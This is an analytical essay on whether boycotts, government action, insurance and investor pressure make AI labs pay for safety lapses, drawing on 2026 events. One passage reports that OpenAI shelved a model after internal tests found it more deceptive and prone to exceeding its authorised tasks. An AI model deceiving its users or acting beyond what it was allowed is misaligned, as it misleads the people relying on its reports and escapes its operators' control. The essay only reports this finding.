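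Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied the best-known boycott, the campaign against companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, and found that pressure to divest did no visible harm to the companies' valuations. Most of the divested shares seem to have passed to investors who didn't mind owning them.

Berk and van Binsbergen argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that we should expect this. In their model, the effect of divestment depends on how much money the boycotters control, how much of the market they boycott, and how closely the boycotted shares move with the rest. Using US data, they estimated that existing divestment raised the targeted companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. In the first section's example, that would lower a $200 billion valuation by less than $0.2 billion. To raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, boycotters would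 need more than 80% of all investable wealth. They therefore advise concerned investors to keep their shares and vote, though that wouldn't work at SpaceX, where Musk controls the vote.

Other researchers find larger effects. Zerbib (2022) estimated that exclusion raised the yearly return on shunned US shares by about 2.8 percentage points between 2007 and 2019, close to Hong and Kacperczyk's figure. Cheng, Jondeau, Mojon and Vayanos (2023) added index funds to a model of green investing and found large falls in the share prices of the most polluting companies, because the remaining active investors had to buy everything the green investors sold.

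Evidence from stock indexes also suggests that buying and selling move prices more than standard models imply. When a share joins an index, funds that track the index have to buy it even though nothing about the company has changed. Older studies found that purchases of 1% of a company's shares raised the price by about 1%. If sales work the same way, a boycott by the owners of 5% of a lab's shares would lower the price by about 5%, while the simple model predicts 0.6%. But the price jump on joining an index has shrunk a lot since the 1990s, so 5% is probably too high for a large, heavily traded company.

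Anthropic's training delay helps show how large a boycott would have to be to change a lab's behaviour. By the earlier estimate, delaying all profits by six weeks lowers the company's value by about 1.3%. In the simple model, refusal by about 10% of investors lowers it by the same amount. If the remaining investors can offset most of the risk, as in the example where only 3 points of the discount are specific to the lab, about 28% of investors would have to refuse. Above these levels, a lab would gain by accepting a delay that brought the investors back. None of the surveys asked investors whether they would offer to return in exchange for a delay.

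## What would make a damaged reputation costly

A scandal gives investors a financial reason to value a lab less, whether or not they disapprove of it, if customers leave, governments shut it out, safety problems delay its products or insurers withdraw. Each of these would cost the lab more if capital were scarce. By December 2026 all four had happened to some degree, and so had a shortage of capital. Most of the losses that anyone can estimate were below 2% of a year's revenue. The main exception is the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which the company said could cost it billions of dollars. That dispute began because Anthropic limited what its models could be used for, not because the models had done harm.

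### Customers leave

The clearest test so far is a boycott of ChatGPT. On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would supply AI to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. OpenAI was replacing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Critics of the deal urged people to delete ChatGPT, and many praised Anthropic's Claude.

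Besides their concerns about safety, some objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a group supporting Donald Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated the immediate effect. The figures below, from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), show changes from the day before.

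| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | – |
| US downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users worldwide, 2 March | +3% | +10% |

ChatGPT uninstalls roughly quadrupled, yet its US daily users were only 2% below the previous week's level. The weekend probably explains part of Saturday's 13% fall. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. A 10% rise in Claude's users therefore equalled only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's.

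By June, the QuitGPT campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If all of them had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, which is 0.7% of its annualised revenue of about $25 billion and less than the Pentagon contract could bring in overall. Many of them probably used the free version, and some won't have cancelled, so the actual loss was likely smaller.

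Difficulty leaving doesn't explain the small loss. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 AI chatbot users, found that they commonly used two or three chatbots. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 had come from ChatGPT. But two-thirds of all respondents used ChatGPT, so most people switching to any rival would come from there.

Claude gained more than ChatGPT lost, at least in percentage terms. Its paid subscriptions grew at a record rate between January and February, according to a Free Press Journal report on an analysis of card payments by 28 million US consumers. The newspaper attributed the growth mainly to the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic had also run popular Super Bowl adverts that month. According to the report's headline, paid users had more than doubled in 2026. By late June, data from the firm that analysed the card payments showed an increase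 of only about 75% since January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Either the two figures use different starting points or some of the new subscribers soon left.

### The gap in demand for the two labs' shares

A month after the boycott began, OpenAI's shares were hard to sell. *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026) reports that about half a dozen institutions wanted to sell some $600 million of them through the broker Next Round Capital, which couldn't find a buyer among hundreds of institutional investors. Buyers had told the same broker they had $2 billion ready for Anthropic's shares.

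Banks' fees widened the gap. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs offered OpenAI's shares to wealthy clients without taking a cut of the profits, while Goldman took its usual cut, often 15% to 20%, on Anthropic's. Goldman's clients were therefore paying more for Anthropic's shares than the quoted price suggests.

The two companies' revenue is a better explanation than the boycott, even though the timing fits the boycott. The revenue figures below are from The Next Web, and the bids are from Parmar.

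| April 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation in last funding round | $852bn | $380bn |
| Valuation implied by secondary bids | About $765bn | About $600bn |
| Annualised revenue | About $25bn | Over $30bn |
| Bid divided by revenue | 31 | 20 |

Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, but its last round had valued it at less than half as much. Even after bidding its price up by more than 50%, buyers were paying less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for each dollar of OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic's true revenue had been only $20 billion, a $600 billion valuation would have been 30 times revenue, about the same as OpenAI's.

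Anthropic was also growing much faster. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. In those months OpenAI missed monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI had missed its target of a billion weekly users at the end of 2025, before anyone called for a boycott.

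The boycott could have caused some of Anthropic's growth, so revenue and reputation may not be entirely separate explanations, but consumers were too small a part of the business for this to matter much. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, according to PitchBook (2026). If consumers supplied the other 20% in February, they were paying about $2.8 billion a year, and a 75% increase would have added $2.1 billion. That is 6% of the $33 billion rise in annualised revenue, even if every new subscriber came because of the Pentagon dispute. Some businesses may have admired Anthropic's stand too, and in April it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But Claude's strength in coding is a more obvious reason for a company to pay for it.

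Investors' explanations barely mention ethics. In Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*, one buyer of secondary shares blamed the weak demand for OpenAI on slower growth, departing executives, competition from Anthropic and a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Anthropic's lead also seems to have begun too early for a recent scandal to have caused it. In *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that the head of the trading platform Caplight said in September 2026 that Anthropic's shares had been the most sought after for about a year.

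Demand for OpenAI's shares then recovered, although the company had not pulled back from working with the Pentagon. In June OpenAI said that ChatGPT would arrive on the military's own AI platform the following month (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). By July buyers were returning because of OpenAI's new models and the success of its coding agent, Codex. Its secondary valuation had risen 20% in three months to $933 billion, though Anthropic still had five buyers for every two for OpenAI. If the boycott had kept investors away, more military work should have kept them away for longer.

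### Governments close markets or cancel contracts

A single regulator can cut an AI lab off from a whole country's customers, whereas a boycott needs many people to act. On 10 January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok over its sexualised images, and Malaysia followed within a day, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute. The Philippines had joined them by 16 January, according to Venzon's *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok, eyes X talks*.

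The blocks were brief. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by 26 January, although APSN (2026) carried an Indonesian announcement of conditional access dating from about 1 February. X, Grok's sister service, had promised safeguards, and an Indonesian official called its written commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

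The direct cost was tiny. xAI earned $1.36 billion from AI products and computing in 2025. If the three countries had supplied 5% of that, which is probably too high, losing them for three weeks would have cost about $4 million. A permanent ban in a large market would cost far more. If it eliminated a fifth of xAI's expected profits for good, it should have cut about $46 billion from the company's $230 billion valuation in January. But investors had little reason to expect such a ban once the first countries to act had settled for promises.

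The Pentagon's action against Anthropic lasted much longer and was potentially far more expensive. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology because it would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 5 March (*Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, Bloomberg, 2026).

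The lost contract, worth up to $200 million, was about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. Anthropic feared losing much more from other customers, and said the government's "unprecedented campaign of retaliation" could cost it billions, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. It later warned investors in its prospectus that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. However, the company had a reason to stress the damage while asking a court for urgent relief, and the prospectus warning doesn't show that customers left.

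The growth of Anthropic's business would have hidden any such effect. Its revenue more than tripled in the months around the designation, and in May investors valued the company at $965 billion. A lasting loss of $2 billion a year would have been about 4% of its revenue by then, enough to take roughly $40 billion off that valuation if profits fell in proportion. A loss of that size would not have been visible in a valuation that had risen by $585 billion since February. The legal dispute over the designation is also unresolved. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

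The designation is also an awkward example of a damaged reputation, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's caution, which other customers seem to have rewarded. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic gained up to $2.1 billion a year from consumers, about ten times the value of the Pentagon contract, although its adverts and new products also contributed to that gain.

In June the government intervened for nearly the opposite reason. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable, and both went offline three days after launch, according to *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings. The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected a quick truce, then another dispute six weeks later. He thought that labs might hesitate to release models if a government order could cost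 them billions, and that foreign customers might switch to domestic ones.

Buyers of Anthropic shares on the secondary market don't seem to have expected lasting harm. In July they valued the company at about $1.2 trillion, a quarter more than in May. Perhaps they also took the order as a sign that its models were unusually powerful. The order could have mattered more to a weaker company, since a lab that has just paid to train a model needs to start selling it.

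### Safety failures delay revenue

A lab can lose sales to a safety problem before the public knows about it. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

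OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers may have waited only about six weeks for an improvement. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion by a tenth, six weeks without the extra revenue would have lost the company about $580 million, or 0.05% of a $1.25 trillion valuation. If the delay instead pushed back all of OpenAI's future profits by six weeks, the method used earlier for Anthropic's training delay gives a loss of 1.3% of the valuation, or about $16 billion.

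The larger figure is only plausible if each model is needed to build the next one, so a delay now also delays every later model. A short delay could also do lasting damage if customers sign long contracts with a rival while they wait. This was a greater risk for OpenAI than for a lab with a clear lead, because OpenAI had already lost ground to Anthropic among businesses.

The recovery in OpenAI's shares that summer shows how much investors care about new models. Its secondary valuation rose by about $155 billion in three months, and traders cited its latest releases as a main reason. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) argued that investors in chips and data centres also expect new models to arrive on schedule, and that markets had so far treated safety concerns as "background noise". Investors would find it harder to ignore a safety failure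 that kept a flagship model off the market for a year, because the lab would still have to pay for the chips.

Shelving GPT-6.1 may have saved OpenAI money, though. Businesses want agents that follow instructions and report honestly on what they did, so the failures in testing were also product flaws. Selling the model could have led to refunds, lost customers or an expensive accident. OpenAI hasn't published a sales forecast for it, and the company's autumn funding round was already in trouble over its finances, so the round can't show what the decision cost.

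As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a scandal didn't cause this delay either. Bad publicity could delay releases only indirectly, by pushing labs or regulators to set stricter tests that more models fail. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are already slowing its releases. If that continues, delays could become the most expensive consequence of safety scandals, and they would also affect labs that had no scandal.

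### Insurers withdraw

Insurance could make labs pay regularly for a poor safety record. An insurer would charge higher premiums to labs it thought were more dangerous, and a lab could lower its premium by taking more care. LawAI, a research organisation, compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner has too little reason to fireproof a house, because some of the benefit goes to the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street benefits from protecting every house, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety or insist on it.

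Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but the figure doesn't show how many policies contain one.

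These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. A hospital whose policy doesn't cover an AI system's mistakes can bear the risk itself, stop using the system, or ask the supplier to pay for any harm, which moves the risk to the lab. Anthropic has already given some customers unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover their losses, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). As exclusions spread, more customers could demand such promises, and one widespread failure could then lead to thousands of claims at once.

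CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. If that were already true of AI, labs should have struggled to sell to businesses in 2026, but Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from businesses, grew faster than ever. Companies may be accepting the risk, or they may not have read their policies closely. A large uninsured loss would test whether they are comfortable with the risk.

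No funding round or loan to a lab is known to have depended on insurance against harm from its AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy thought the real figure was much lower. Five months later OpenAI completed its $122 billion round, more than 400 times the $300 million. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic told investors its current policy might not provide enough cover, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophe. Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever despite these warnings.

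A rich lab can pay ordinary claims itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but that the company had $131 billion on hand when it published its prospectus. That would have covered the settlement 87 times. Premiums for insuring its directors against lawsuits were rising, but even a very large increase would be trivial next to the company's spending on computing power.

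Shareholders also have little reason to insist that a lab insure against a catastrophe. They can lose only what they invested, so if an accident did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted a $1.5 trillion lab, the victims would bear most of the cost. Insurance matters more to a smaller company, such as the struggling Character.AI, where a few wrongful-death lawsuits could use up the money investors had just put in.

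### Capital becomes scarce

A lab with more willing investors than shares to sell can do without those who worry about safety, but that becomes harder when money is short. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which would make it easier for trouble at one company to spread to others.

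Share prices had already become unstable. After the sell-offs of 5 and 20 November, two major US indexes were in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Investors were being more careful, so safer labs had a chance to benefit if investors cared about safety.

The evidence points partly to investors retreating from AI companies in general. In April, news that OpenAI had missed its targets sent CoreWeave's shares down 7% and SoftBank's down nearly 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies had direct reasons to suffer, CoreWeave through its chip rentals and SoftBank through its stake in OpenAI. In November, many investors treated Anthropic as a stand-in for AI companies in general, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). Investors who treat a company that way will sell its shares when they lose faith in AI, however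 careful the company is.

Investors did choose between labs when buying new shares, though. Anthropic completed its IPO between the two sell-offs, while OpenAI was still trying to finish a much smaller round. Anthropic had the better reputation for safety, so this looks like the result safety campaigners would hope for.

But Anthropic also had much better finances. It brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI was burning billions every month. Investors who cared only about money would have made the same choice. Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected its caution to attract many investors. Mowshowitz thought that in its prospectus, Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

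A shortage of capital could even favour less careful labs. Safety work costs money now, and delaying a model postpones revenue, so a cautious lab may look financially weaker just when investors care most about cash. The market's reaction to Anthropic's training delay doesn't support this, but Anthropic had just raised more than it could spend in a few months, and a lab running out of money might not have delayed training.

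Even Anthropic can't ignore investors for long. Its cash at the time of the prospectus and the nearly $120 billion it raised in November add up to about $250 billion, less than a third of the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing power. It will have to get the rest from customers, lenders and shareholders over several years. OpenAI has somewhat smaller commitments but far less money coming in, so a safety discount would hurt it sooner.

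To find out whether investors favour safer labs, researchers would need to compare two labs with similar finances but different safety records, both raising money in a weak market. No such pair exists yet. Interest rates may provide the first useful comparison, because they are easier to compare than valuations and lenders can charge different rates to companies with the same credit rating.

| Condition | Has it occurred? | Measurable sign that it is costing a lab |
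| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers leave | Yes, on a small scale, at ChatGPT in early 2026 | Paid cancellations stay high for months, and large business customers switch and give safety as the reason |
| Governments close markets or cancel contracts | Yes. Three countries briefly blocked Grok, and the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its limits on use | The lab reports lost revenue in the affected country, or other customers cancel after a government acts |
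| Safety failures delay revenue | Yes, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though the cost is unknown | Analysts cut their revenue forecasts after a delay, or customers sign with a rival while they wait |
| Insurers withdraw | Partly. Exclusions have spread, mainly for companies that use AI | Lenders make cover a condition of a loan, or labs set aside large sums for uninsured claims |
| Capital becomes scarce | Partly, since October 2026 | After a scandal at one lab, it pays a higher interest rate than a lab with similar finances |
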